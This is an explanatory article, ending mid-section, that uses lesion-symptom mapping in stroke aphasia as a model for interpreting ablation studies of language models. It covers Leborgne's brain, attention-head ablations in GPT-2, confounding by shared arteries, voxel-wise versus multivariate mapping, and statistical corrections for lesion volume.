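# Lesion-symptom mapping in stroke aphasia as a model for ablation studies of neural networks: controlling for lesion size and shared pathways

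## What damage can show about function, in brains and in neural networks

Aphasia is the loss or impairment of language after brain damage, most often from a stroke in the left half of the brain. Since the nineteenth century, neurologists have used it to work out which parts of the brain language depends on. They record what a patient can no longer do, find where the damage (the lesion) is, and infer that the damaged tissue served the lost ability. Lesion-symptom mapping does this statistically, by testing across many patients whether damage at each place in the brain is associated with lower test scores. Researchers who study artificial neural networks use a similar procedure called ablation. They remove part of a trained network, or overwrite its output with an uninformative value, and measure what the network then does worse.

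### One patient and one network

Louis Victor Leborgne suddenly lost his speech and entered the Bicêtre hospital in Paris in 1839, aged 30. He stayed there for 21 years, able to say only a few words, and his right side later became paralysed. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca treated him for a gangrenous leg. Leborgne died, and at the autopsy Broca found a lesion towards the back of the left inferior frontal gyrus, a fold low on the side of the frontal lobe. Broca took this as evidence that speech is located in this region, now called Broca's area.

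Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on a copying task. The network received four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. The intact network gets this right 99.5% of the time. Huang switched off each of its 144 attention heads (small units that move information between words) in turn, picked the five whose removal did the most harm on half of the examples, and measured their effect again on the other half. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. For heads drawn at random, the average drop was 0.029 nats, or about 3%.

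In both cases, the inference is that if removing X impairs Y, then X was needed for Y under those conditions. The conditions matter a good deal, and in Leborgne's case they were one man's brain, two decades after he lost his speech, and what a surgeon noticed when consulted about his leg. The GPT-2 small result came from one network and one kind of prompt, with heads removed by zeroing.

### Aphasia, stroke and the wiring of the brain

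A stroke is a blockage or bleed in a blood vessel of the brain, and the tissue that depends on the vessel dies. The resulting aphasia takes different forms, so clinicians test several abilities separately.

Naming means finding the word for a pictured object. Piai, in *Lesion-symptom mapping*, distinguishes patients who produce a word related in meaning, an unrelated real word, or a non-word, and links these errors to damage in somewhat different places. Repetition means saying back a word or sentence just heard. Bates, Wilson and colleagues (2003), in *Voxel-based lesion–symptom mapping*, measured fluency and comprehension with a standard battery. Its fluency score combines articulation, word-finding and sentence building, and its comprehension score averages yes/no questions, single-word recognition, and commands of one, two or three parts. The "Y" of the inference therefore often combines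 several abilities, and a patient can score badly on fluency for at least three reasons.

A brain scan divides tissue into small cubes called voxels. *How covariate control can bias our insights into brain architecture and pathology* (Sperber, Gallucci and colleagues, 2026) uses scans whose voxels were 2 millimetres across after processing. A specialist or an algorithm marks each voxel as damaged or intact, and the total volume of the damaged voxels is the lesion volume. Some voxels hold grey matter, which contains the cell bodies of neurons and forms the brain's folded outer sheet, the cortex. Others hold white matter, the fibres that join one region to another. Fibres that run together form a tract, which can pass beneath cortex that it does not serve. A stroke there may cut the tract, so that two healthy regions lose contact with each other, which neurologists call disconnection. Tract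 load is the share of a tract that a lesion has destroyed.

Leborgne's brain survives in a Paris museum, and a team led by the neuropsychologist Nina Dronkers scanned it in 2007. In *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2015) laid the lesion over an atlas of tracts from 129 healthy adults. They estimated that the stroke had destroyed 76.6% of a tract between Broca's area and the lower parietal lobe, and 59.5% of the long segment of the arcuate fasciculus. The long segment joins Broca's area to Wernicke's area, a region further back that is traditionally linked to comprehension. Broca had examined only the surface of the brain. The percentages are approximate because the atlas comes from other people's brains, but the damage clearly extended far beyond the area Broca linked to speech.

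*The neuroanatomy of Broca's aphasia* (Pracar, Biondo and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of stroke survivors at least six months after their strokes. One group of 39 had Broca's aphasia, a syndrome of halting speech with comparatively spared comprehension, and the other 41 had recovered normal language scores. The tissue damaged much more often in the first group included 99.2% of one part of the insula, a patch of cortex buried under the frontal and temporal lobes, but only 23.4% of one subdivision of Broca's area and almost none of the rest. According to earlier work reviewed in the paper, damage to Broca's area alone causes temporary aphasia.

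### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through twelve layers, and the network uses the output of the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. An attention head carries information from one position in the text to another. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* that some of a head's weights determine which positions contribute, and others determine what information is carried from them. A feed-forward block, or MLP, has thousands of neurons and processes each position separately. A component is any part that a researcher can remove on its own, from a single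 neuron to a whole layer.

Each component adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and later components take their input from that sum. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel. Any component's output can therefore influence any later component. Four of Huang's five heads are in the first two layers, upstream of nearly everything else in the network, so removing them could impair copying even if they have little to do with copying in particular.

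### Necessary, specific, computing

Reports of lesions and ablations often conflate three claims: that X is necessary for Y, that X is specific to Y, and that X computes Y.

A deficit on its own supports only necessity, and that with reservations. The vocabulary is treacherous here. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* puts it that a lesion of X can be sufficient to impair Y without being necessary for impairing it, since other damage may do the same. "Damage to X is sufficient for the deficit" and "X is necessary for the ability" are one statement in two forms. Neither implies that X can do the job unaided, or that the researcher has found everything the job requires, a limit that Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) stress in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*

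It is hard to show from patients' lesions even that a particular region is necessary for a function. Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, divide a lesion into a critical part, which causes the symptom, and an incidental part, which was damaged along with it but does not cause the symptom. The two parts cannot be distinguished from a single patient. Seghier and Price also question whether a region was ever "necessary" if the ability returns once surviving circuits adapt. They prefer to call such a region "critical", meaning that damage there affects the function and may produce symptoms at some point. They think lesion data can establish only that the symptom is more likely with the lesion than without it.

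Showing that damage affects a specific function requires testing a second one. Leborgne's lesion did not affect only speech. He was also paralysed, which Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues attribute to damage in the tract that carries movement commands to the spinal cord. For GPT-2 small, Huang compared the loss on copying with the loss on simple addition. Ablating the five heads hurt copying more, by 0.139 nats, but ablating random heads produced a gap that large often enough (p = 0.078) that the result was inconclusive. In a larger rerun, the gap shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). Huang therefore claims that ablating the five heads has a larger effect than ablating comparable heads, but declines to say that the five "compute" copying.

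Li and Subramani ran this check on a larger scale, with six tasks and five models. For each task, an automated method selected the heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered most. Removing a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set, or 5.4 points more with a second selection method. When they selected individual neurons instead, the difference rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points, though few of the same neurons were selected from one example of a task to the next. Ablating whole heads and blocks can thus show that they are necessary for a task but reveal little about that task in particular.

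Neurologists have a stricter standard, the double dissociation. If damage at one site impairs task A and spares task B, the result is a dissociation, but B may simply be the easier task. If damage at another site impairs B and spares A, the two results form a double dissociation, which difficulty alone cannot explain. *Methods matter* describes this pattern as the classical ground for tying a function to a region.

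Crossed deficits, in which two lesions each impair a different ability, do not prove that a system has separate modules. The evidence comes from damaged neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice (1991) lesioned a small network trained to read words, and it made errors like those of deep dyslexia, a disorder in which a patient may read a word as another with a similar meaning. David Plaut and Shallice (1993) then produced crossed deficits by graded damage to networks without separate modules. Recent aphasia tests on damaged language models descend from this work, but nobody built those models to imitate a disorder.

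The claim that X computes Y needs still more evidence. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, zeroed five heads in a model of the Qwen family, chosen for their effect on sums with clock times. The right answer lost 1.875 nats, while no other kind of question lost more than 0.486. Restoring the leading head's normal activity over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. By the usual standards, this head has a role in time arithmetic. Quirke then copied its state from a prompt that asked for addition into one that asked for subtraction. If the state held the instruction to add, the answer should have moved towards the sum, and the sum did gain 1.209 nats. But a control state from a prompt that also asked for subtraction raised the sum by 1.338. The head's state carried over the general context of the prompt.

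Quirke ran the full version of this test on about eight of fifteen pairings of model and question type and found no clean transfer in any. The method did recover states of a known, transferable kind in other settings, but it may still miss whatever these heads hold.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Three terms from the study of cause and effect help sort out what else can produce a deficit. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with dental examples.

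People who own more bookshelves have less gum disease because wealthier and better educated people own more bookshelves and look after their teeth better. Social position is a confounder, a common cause of both things being compared, and a fair comparison has to hold it fixed. In stroke, the confounder is the blocked artery. When one blockage kills two neighbouring regions, only one of which serves speech, damage to the other is also correlated with poor speech.

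A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. For example, social position affects gum health partly through the ability to pay for a dentist, so comparing only people with equal access to dentists removes that part of the effect. Likewise, a frontal lesion may harm speech by cutting a tract, and comparing only patients with equal damage to that tract removes this part of the lesion's effect. That is sensible when studying the role of the cortex, but it is a mistake when studying the whole lesion, because the tract damage is part of what the lesion does.

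A collider is a common effect of two causes, and holding it fixed can create an association between them. For example, tooth decay and gum disease both cause tooth loss. Among people who have lost teeth, those with little decay are more likely to have gum disease, even if the two diseases are unrelated in the general population. A study that enrols only people with aphasia runs the same risk. If damage at either of two places in the brain can cause aphasia, patients spared at one place will tend to have damage at the other.

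Lesion volume is hard to classify under these headings. A blockage low in the arterial tree causes both a large lesion and damage at a given voxel, so volume seems to be a proxy for a confounder. But volume is also the sum of the damaged voxels, which makes it their common effect. Sperber and colleagues found that volume correlated with damage at almost every voxel, and they consider volume and location inseparable as causes.

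### What corresponds to what

| In patients | In networks | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with a lesion | Ablated copy of the network | Patients differed before the stroke; the copies were identical |
| Voxel | Component | A voxel is a cube of space, whatever lies in it; a component is a working part of the design |
| Lesion volume | Ablation size: units removed, or change in activations or in the output distribution | Volume has one obvious unit; the measures of ablation size can disagree |
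| White-matter tract | Shared pathway: a channel or component that carries signals for many behaviours | A tract joins particular regions; the residual stream is open to every later component |

The amount of damage affects what a lesion can show about function, both in brains and in neural networks. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), removing the 0.5% of units most closely tied to grammar lowered a model's score on a grammar test by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for removing random units. When 5% of units were removed, the drops were 15.17% and 12.72%, so the choice of units mattered much less.

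The differences between lesion-symptom mapping and network ablation mostly favour ablation. Strokes follow blood vessels, and those that cause Broca's aphasia are usually large and confined to the territory of the middle cerebral artery, so some combinations of damage are very common and others never occur. In a network, an experimenter can remove any component or set of components. This eliminates one shared cause of damage and deficit, but an ablation can still disrupt far more than the function of the component removed.

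Each patient also has a different brain, usually with no test score from before the stroke. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* calls the lesion method "quasi-experimental" because earlier small strokes or impairments may have contributed to the deficit. In a network study, every ablation starts from the same network, and the researcher can run the intact and damaged versions on identical prompts. However, one network is still only one case, no matter how many ablations it undergoes. When Huang repeated the copying experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the selected heads passed the specificity test they had failed in the larger model.

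Finally, patients recover over months and sometimes years, as other tissue takes over. An ablated network learns nothing unless someone retrains it, although later components may partly compensate within the same forward pass (self-repair). The network is therefore most like a patient in the first days after a stroke. Sperber and colleagues tested patients within ten days of the stroke, whereas Bates and colleagues waited at least a year, by which time the remaining deficits reflect what the brain could not relearn.

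## Making a lesion-symptom map, and how blood vessels distort it

No one could tell from Leborgne's brain alone which part of his large lesion had caused his loss of speech. Lesion-symptom mapping compares many patients with different lesions, and it works best when damage at one place is independent of damage at another. Strokes don't meet this condition because the damage they cause follows the blood vessels.

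### From scans to a map

The first step is to trace each patient's lesion on a brain scan, which produces a mask, a map of the damaged voxels. In *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses* (Moore, Rorden and colleagues, 2026), a trained expert traced the lesions by hand on the hospital scans of 959 stroke patients. Whoever traces the lesions should not know how the patients performed, and the neurologist who traced them for Bates and colleagues did not know.

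Because brains differ in size and shape, software then warps each scan and its mask onto a standard brain, so that a given voxel marks roughly the same spot in everyone. Large lesions make this harder because the software matches tissue, and dead tissue matches nothing in the standard brain. *Stable multivariate lesion symptom mapping* describes a common fix, which is to temporarily fill the lesion with a mirror image of the healthy tissue in the opposite hemisphere.

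Next, the researcher drops voxels where too few patients have damage, since comparing two patients who have damage there with ninety-eight who don't reveals little. Ivanova, Herron and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical comparison of univariate versus multivariate methods*, give the standard minimum as 5–10% of the sample. Researchers haven't settled whether a minimum helps. Moore and colleagues were surprised to get more accurate maps without one, because earlier simulations had suggested the opposite. Strokes rarely damage some areas, such as the tip of the temporal lobe, so an empty patch there on the map is not evidence that the area is unimportant.

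At each voxel that remains, the researcher splits the patients into those with damage there and those without, and compares their test scores. The usual statistic is

t = (mean score without damage − mean score with damage) / standard error of the difference.

A large t means that the gap between the groups is large relative to the scatter of the scores and the number of patients.

A brain may need 100,000 of these tests. At the customary 5% level, about 5,000 of them would come out significant even if lesions had no bearing on the scores at all. The standard protection is a permutation test, which Mirman, Landrigan and colleagues (2016), in *Corrections for multiple comparisons in voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping*, set out as follows:

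1. Shuffle the scores among the patients, so that each lesion is paired with someone else's score.
2. Rerun the test at every voxel and write down the largest t found anywhere in the brain.
3. Repeat this many times (they used 1,000 shuffles).
4. Find the value that the largest t exceeded in only 5% of the shuffles, and keep only those voxels of the real map whose t is higher.

The lesions stay whole throughout, so the threshold accounts for the tendency of neighbouring voxels to be damaged together. A popular variant keeps whole clusters of voxels that are larger than expected by chance. Mirman and colleagues tested it on 124 patients, using the percentage of damage to one known area as each patient's "score". The resulting cluster was about twice the size of that area.

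Permutation only controls for chance. The shuffles show how large t can get when damage is unrelated to the scores everywhere in the brain. Once damage to one area does lower the scores, areas that strokes tend to destroy along with it will also pass the threshold. Those results are statistically correct, because damage to those areas does go with lower scores.

### Fluency and comprehension in 101 patients

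Before 2003, researchers usually grouped patients by lesion site, or by whether they had a deficit, and overlaid the lesions of each group. The first approach can miss regions that nobody thought to examine, and the second loses the difference between a mild deficit and a severe one. Bates and colleagues introduced the voxel-by-voxel method to avoid both problems. They studied 101 patients with left-hemisphere strokes and some language impairment, and ran a t-test at each voxel, once for fluency and once for comprehension. To correct for the number of tests, they limited the expected proportion of false positives.

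Fluency suffered most from damage to the insula and to the white matter under the parietal lobe, where the arcuate fasciculus runs. Comprehension suffered most from damage to the middle temporal gyrus, a fold on the side of the temporal lobe, and less from damage to frontal and parietal cortex. Neurologists had expected this contrast between front and back, but Broca's and Wernicke's areas were not the ones most reliably tied to the deficits. The fluency and comprehension maps also had a correlation of 0.59 across voxels.

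Bates and colleagues considered that the insula might stand out only because strokes that damage it usually damage Broca's area as well. To test this, they reran the whole map with the state of a voxel at the centre of Broca's area as a covariate, which amounts to comparing patients who are alike at that point. The insula still mattered. When they controlled for a voxel in the insula instead, Broca's area no longer mattered much. Similarly, the middle temporal gyrus still mattered after they adjusted for Wernicke's area, but Wernicke's area no longer mattered after they adjusted for the middle temporal gyrus.

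This was a sensible check, but it accounted for only one potentially confounding area at a time and used a single voxel to represent each area. A patient whose lesion destroyed half of Broca's area but missed its centre was counted as having an intact Broca's area.

### A worked example with two areas

Suppose 100 patients have had strokes near two neighbouring areas, A and B. Damage to A lowers a patient's score on a language test by 20 points, while damage to B has no effect on the score. One artery supplies both areas, so most patients have damage to both or neither.

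| Damage | Patients | Points lost by each |
|---|---|---|
| Neither area | 40 | 0 |
| A only | 10 | 20 |
| B only | 10 | 0 |
| Both areas | 40 | 20 |

A voxel-by-voxel map tests B on its own. Of the 50 patients with damage to B, 40 lost 20 points, so the group's average loss is 16. Of the other 50, only 10 lost 20 points, so the average is 4. Damage to B therefore appears to cause a loss of 12 points. In general, the loss falsely attributed to B equals the loss caused by A multiplied by the difference between the two groups' rates of damage to A, here 20 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 12.

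If nothing else affects the scores, t for area B is about 7.4, which would remain significant after any of the usual corrections. With 10,000 patients in the same proportions, damage to B would still appear to lower the score by 12 points, and t would be about 75.

Damage to A still appears to lower scores the most, by 20 points, but only if we treat A as one unit. Suppose instead that A has five parts, that damage to any one of them lowers a patient's score by the full 20 points, and that no stroke damages more than one, so that each part is damaged in 10 patients. Those 10 have lost 20 points. The other 90 include 40 who have lost 20 points through damage to another part of A, so the 90 have lost 8.9 points on average. Damage to each part of A now appears to lower scores by 11.1 points, less than the 12 points for B, so the map peaks at B even though B does nothing.

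Comparing patients in the table who have the same status in A corrects this problem. Among both the 50 patients with damage to A and the 50 without it, those who have lost B score no worse than those who have not. This comparison is possible only because 20 patients have damage to just one area. If every stroke had damaged both areas or neither, no analysis could separate their effects. In a neural network, the same problem arises only if researchers ablate components in groups, such as whole layers at a time.

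### How far the map shifts

This error is hard to measure in real patients because nobody knows the true site of a real deficit. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, therefore combined real lesions with invented deficits. They mirrored the scans of 581 patients with recent strokes onto one hemisphere. Then they picked a voxel, assigned a deficit to every patient with damage there and to nobody else, and mapped this deficit in the usual way.

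Mah and colleagues tested each voxel with Fisher's exact test, which suits yes-or-no data. The test uses a two-by-two table of patients (voxel damaged or intact, deficit present or absent) to calculate the probability of an association at least as strong as the one observed if damage and deficit were unrelated. After correcting for the number of tests, they measured the distance from the chosen voxel to the centre of the significant cluster. They did this for each of the 90,469 voxels where at least four patients had damage.

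The mean displacement was 15.7 mm (standard deviation 9.15 mm), which is enough to move a function into a different lobe, or from grey matter to white. The errors tended to shift sites in the cortex into the deep white matter, and they shifted frontal, temporal and parietal sites towards the middle cerebral artery and its branches.

A deficit that depends on a single voxel is unrealistic, and the significant cluster for such a deficit always contains the true site. So Mah and colleagues also simulated deficits that depended on whole Brodmann areas, which are numbered divisions of the cortex. A patient who had lost at least 20% of the area had a 90% chance of the deficit. The map's centre was displaced by 15.9 mm on average, and its peak by 15.2 mm.

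Mah and colleagues then simulated a deficit with two possible causes. They based it on spatial neglect, a common result of stroke in which patients ignore one side of the space around them. Some studies had traced neglect to Brodmann area 39, in the lower parietal lobe, and area 44, in the frontal lobe. Another had traced it to the superior temporal gyrus. In the simulation, damage to either area 39 or area 44 caused the deficit, but the standard analysis produced a map that fell mostly outside both areas and was centred in the superior temporal gyrus. The method could therefore have produced the earlier temporal result even if neglect comes from damage to areas 39 and 44, though the simulation does not prove that it does.

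A larger study would not have solved this problem. Adding patients reduces random error, but new patients have much the same arteries as the old ones, so the same areas still die together. Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018), in *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*, compare stroke with an imaginary disease that destroys single voxels at random. Given enough patients with that disease, ordinary voxel-by-voxel mapping would find a function's true site, but with stroke patients it gives an increasingly precise estimate of the wrong site. A second laboratory that repeats the stroke study will probably find the same wrong site.

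### The dispute that followed

Mah and colleagues concluded that researchers should model all voxels together. In a commentary on the paper, Hans-Otto Karnath and David Smith also favoured joint models, but of a few large regions. Nachev (2014), in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, replied that large regions only hide the displacement inside their borders. Nachev also thought Karnath and Smith gave the wrong reason for joint models. In Nachev's view, the main reason is the structure of lesions, which would hold even if every function had a single site in the brain.

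Ivanova and colleagues later criticised the original simulation because it made no adjustment for lesion volume (a correction Nachev considers harmful), included voxels where fewer than 1% of patients had damage, and treated every deficit as all-or-nothing. In their own simulations, voxel-by-voxel methods misplaced the target by an average of only 6 to 8 mm. This figure is not directly comparable with the original 16 mm, because they averaged over several measures, some of which used the distance to the target's nearest edge rather than its centre. Still, a carefully run analysis seems to misplace the target by some distance, but less than 16 mm.

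### Modelling all voxels at once

A multivariate map comes from a single model that predicts each patient's score from the whole lesion. In the simplest version, every voxel has a weight, and the predicted loss is the sum of the weights of the damaged voxels. When fitted to the hundred patients above with A and B as its only variables, this model correctly gives A a weight of 20 and B a weight of 0.

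In real data, with a hundred patients and tens of thousands of voxels, infinitely many sets of weights fit the scores equally well. Fitting the model therefore requires another rule for choosing among them, and two methods are common.

Support vector regression penalizes large weights and ignores prediction errors below a set margin, which keeps it from fitting every quirk of the sample. The version that Ivanova and colleagues tested also allows some non-linear effects, so damage to two places together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. A permutation test then shows which weights are larger than expected by chance.

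Sparse canonical correlation finds a weighted combination of voxels that correlates as strongly as possible with the scores, while a penalty forces most weights to exactly zero. The voxels with nonzero weights form the map. To decide how many voxels to keep, the software repeatedly fits the model to some patients and predicts the scores of the rest. If the predictions are no better than chance, the software returns no map.

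Mah and colleagues tried a support vector machine, a close relative of the first method, on their simulated neglect patients. It gave its largest weights to voxels in areas 39 and 44, whereas the voxel-by-voxel analysis had implicated the temporal lobe. In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) found that two multivariate methods recovered simulated deficits almost perfectly.

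These models are weak when two neighbouring voxels are nearly always damaged together. The scores then contain little information about which voxel matters, so the result depends on the model's rule. According to *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, some models arbitrarily keep one of the two and drop the other. Other models spread the weight over both, so a voxel that matters can get a small weight.

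Sperber and Umarova (2024), in *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology*, showed how much this can matter outside simulations. They used lesions and test scores from 180 stroke patients, and drew 100 random samples of 120 patients each. Their multivariate model was the lasso, a regression that sets most weights to zero. When they simulated a deficit from damage to one region, the lasso found that region almost every time and rarely added another, while testing each region separately, as voxel-by-voxel mapping does with voxels, flagged many that had no part in the deficit. But when they used the patients' real scores for attention and visuoconstructive ability, the regions the lasso selected changed drastically from one sample to the next.

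The sample may have been too small, or the real deficits may come from damage to many regions, which a method that keeps only a few will represent badly. Sperber and Umarova also make the more basic point that these models learn what predicts a deficit. If ten regions usually die together and damage to one of them causes the deficit, all ten predict it, and including them in one equation does not by itself show which one is the cause.

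### Comparisons of the methods

Ivanova and colleagues compared five voxel-by-voxel methods with eight multivariate ones, using the lesions of 340 patients with left-hemisphere strokes. They simulated scores from the damage to a known region and varied the region, the noise and the number of patients. No method produced a map of the true region alone. Support vector regression and the voxel-by-voxel test with the strictest permutation threshold were the most accurate, misplacing the target by 6.0 and 6.1 mm on average. The other seven multivariate methods were off by 8 to 13 mm. When two regions contributed to the deficit, every method did worse, though some of the multivariate ones then had a slight advantage.

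Accuracy stopped improving at about 130 patients. Beyond that, larger samples missed less of the target but flagged more tissue outside it, as one would expect if collateral damage was reaching statistical significance. Maps of real deficits also varied with the sample. Ivanova and colleagues mapped three language scores in 168 patients, then repeated the analysis on random subsets of 126, three quarters of the group. The peak of the new map was on average 20.6 mm from the peak of the full one.

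They advise running both kinds of analysis and trusting the areas where the results agree. This protects well against noise, because the two kinds rarely produced false positives together when tested on random scores. It is less effective against distortion from the arteries, since both use the same lesions.

Moore and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far, with 384,780 simulated analyses. Their targets were spheres about 2 cm across, placed all over the brain. Part of the study compared sparse canonical correlation with voxel-by-voxel tests, using the same patients and settings for both.

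| Result | Voxel-by-voxel | Sparse canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses with a significant result | 79.8% | 63.0% |
| Significant maps that touched the target | 52.7% | 44.2% |
| Share of the target found | 24% | 15% |
| Share of flagged voxels outside the target | 98.5% | 93.6% |

The multivariate method was more selective but missed more of the target. Neither column is reassuring, although some overspill was inevitable because the targets were small compared with most lesions. The settings mattered at least as much as the choice of method. With the best combination of settings, which included a permutation threshold and an adjustment for lesion volume, voxel-by-voxel maps found 68% of the target on average, but 84% of the flagged voxels lay outside it.

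Walker, Kurteff and colleagues (2026), in *Critical‐Network Lesion‐Symptom Mapping*, give a reason to be careful about choosing between maps by how well they predict new patients' scores. Their method divides the brain into the regions of an atlas and tries out sets of regions. For each set, it predicts the score from the amounts of damage inside and outside the set. It keeps the best-predicting set and all others that predict about equally well.

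They tested it on the lesions of 109 patients, with a simulated deficit that came from two language regions. Once they added realistic noise, support vector regression recovered the true regions better than the best-predicting set did. In most runs, one of the runners-up in prediction recovered them better than either, but in a real study nobody would have known which one to pick.

Walker and colleagues also reexamined fluency and comprehension, the two scores that Bates and colleagues had mapped. The regions that best predicted fluency depended on the atlas. With two atlases that include white-matter tracts, the method selected tracts, especially the superior longitudinal fasciculus, which connects the frontal lobe to the regions behind it. With an atlas that does not label tracts separately, it selected the posterior insula, the putamen and cortex near the motor strip, and its predictions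 were worse.

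## Controlling for lesion volume in patients

Patients with large lesions tend to score worse on most language tests. Any voxel that large lesions often include will therefore be associated with low scores, whatever the tissue there does. Lesion size varies widely between patients. Thye and Mirman (2018), in *Relative contributions of lesion location and lesion size*, studied 128 people with aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke, whose lesions ranged from 5 to 376 ml.

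Suppose each of the hundred patients with strokes near areas A and B has a lesion volume of 10 ml, plus 30 ml for each area damaged. As before, only damage to A lowers the score.

| Damage | Patients | Lesion volume | Points lost by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither area | 40 | 10 ml | 0 |
| A only | 10 | 40 ml | 20 |
| B only | 10 | 40 ml | 0 |
| Both areas | 40 | 70 ml | 20 |

Patients with 10 ml lesions lose no points, those with 40 ml lesions lose 10 on average, and those with 70 ml lesions lose 20. The correlation between volume and points lost is 0.89, although volume itself causes no loss in this example. Volume predicts the loss because large lesions include A. They also include B, which helps explain why B appears responsible for the loss on an uncorrected map.

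Most researchers respond by adjusting for volume, but they do it in several ways that can give quite different maps.

### The corrections as formulas

For each patient, let Y be the points lost on the test, V the lesion volume, and D the state of one voxel (1 if damaged, 0 if intact). An uncorrected map fits Y = a + bD at every voxel and plots b, the loss that goes with damage there, or the t value for b. The most familiar correction enters volume as a covariate:

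Y = a + bD + cV.

Here b compares patients whose lesions have the same volume. *Lesion-Symptom Mapping Workshop*, a set of slides by Garcea, Stoll and Wild for researchers learning the method, includes four other corrections. Three use residuals, which are what remains of a variable after subtracting the part that volume predicts.

- **Regressing volume out of the score.** Predict Y from V, keep the residual Y* = Y − (predicted Y), and fit Y* = a + bD.
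- **Regressing volume out of the lesion map.** Predict D from V at each voxel, keep the residual D* = D − (predicted D), and fit Y = a + bD*.
- **Regressing volume out of both.** Fit Y* = a + bD*.
- **Direct total lesion volume control.** Replace D with D/√V, so that an intact voxel keeps the value 0 and a damaged one gets 1/√V, and fit Y = a + b(D/√V).

Under direct control, a damaged voxel in a 100 ml lesion counts half as much as one in a 25 ml lesion. This method does not regress on volume or change the score.

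When each voxel has its own linear regression, three of the five corrections give exactly the same b: volume as a covariate, volume regressed out of the lesion map, and volume regressed out of both the map and the scores. This is a standard result in regression theory. However, regressing volume out of the lesion map only lowers t, because the scores still vary with volume and this variation counts as unexplained scatter. In multivariate models with non-linear effects, b can differ as well.

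Regressing volume out of the score alone gives a smaller b because it attributes to volume everything that volume can predict, including losses caused by damage at the voxel itself. If r is the correlation between damage at the voxel and volume, this b equals the b from the other three methods multiplied by 1 − r². The reduction is therefore largest at voxels where damage is usually part of a large lesion.

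DeMarco and Turkeltaub (2018), in *A multivariate lesion symptom mapping toolbox and examination of lesion‐volume biases*, compared corrections for lesion volume in people with long-standing damage from left-hemisphere strokes. Without adequate control, both support vector regression and the voxel-by-voxel method were strongly biased towards associations across the whole brain, so using a multivariate model does not remove the need to control for volume. All three methods that regressed out volume removed the bias, and the most sensitive regressed it out of both the scores and the lesion maps. Lugtmeijer, Geerligs and colleagues (2021), in *Are visual working memory and episodic memory distinct processes?*, used that method in a study of memory after stroke because they considered it stricter than direct total lesion volume control but not too strict.

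Correcting for lesion volume also changes what the map shows. An uncorrected map shows whether damage at a location is associated with a worse score. According to *Neuroanatomy of post-stroke depression*, once volume has been regressed out of both the score and the lesion data, the map shows whether the score is more closely related to damage at that location than to damage in the rest of the brain. A region can be necessary for the ability and still appear only in the uncorrected map.

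### How much location adds to size

Thye and Mirman asked how well lesion location predicts a deficit once lesion size is known. They used five scores. Two were broad measures, one of overall aphasia severity on a standard battery and one of picture naming. The other three came from a statistical reduction of 17 tests and represented semantics (the handling of meaning), speech production and speech recognition.

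To avoid testing a map on the same patients used to make it, they divided the 128 participants into eight groups of 16. They made a map from seven of the groups, then measured how much of the mapped region each patient in the eighth had lost. After repeating this for every group, they had two predictors for each patient, the lesion volume and the share of the mapped region destroyed. They ran the procedure once with voxel-by-voxel maps and once with sparse canonical correlation.

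| Score | Correlation with lesion volume | Variance explained by volume | Did location improve the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall severity | −0.55 | 31% | No |
| Picture naming | −0.45 | 21% | No |
| Semantics | −0.32 | 10% | No |
| Speech production | −0.28 | 8% | Yes |
| Speech recognition | −0.04 | 0.1% | Yes |

Both mapping methods produced the results in the last column. Sparse canonical correlation did slightly better, but even with this method, damage to the mapped region correlated only modestly with speech production (−0.26) and speech recognition (−0.28) after controlling for lesion volume. Each correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between patients.

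Thye and Mirman explain the pattern by what each test requires. Naming a picture requires recognizing it, finding the word and pronouncing it, so damage in many places can lower the score, and a larger lesion is more likely to hit at least one of them. Speech recognition seems to depend on a small area. Its multivariate map contained 1,500 voxels, mostly in Heschl's gyrus, where the cortex first receives sound. The map for overall severity contained 160,628 voxels and covered much of the territory of the middle cerebral artery. The share of such a large region that is damaged is almost the same measure as lesion volume, so it could add hardly any information to lesion volume.

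Location can matter for naming even when it adds nothing to a prediction from volume. Suppose that damage to A and damage to B each lower naming scores by 10 points in the hundred patients. The points lost are then exactly (V − 10)/3, so volume predicts every score perfectly. Both areas drop to zero on a map with volume as a covariate, although damage to them caused the entire loss. The same thing happens if A and B can compensate for each other, so that patients lose 20 points only when both are damaged.

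The maps in this study already used direct total lesion volume control, but for severity, naming and semantics, damage to the mapped regions was still no more informative than lesion volume. Because this correction may have been too weak, Thye and Mirman also tried regressing volume out of the scores. This eliminated the regions for severity and naming, but it also eliminated large parts of the regions for the other scores, including the two that lesion location had helped to predict, and they suspect that regressing out volume produces false negatives.

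### Splitting the scores instead

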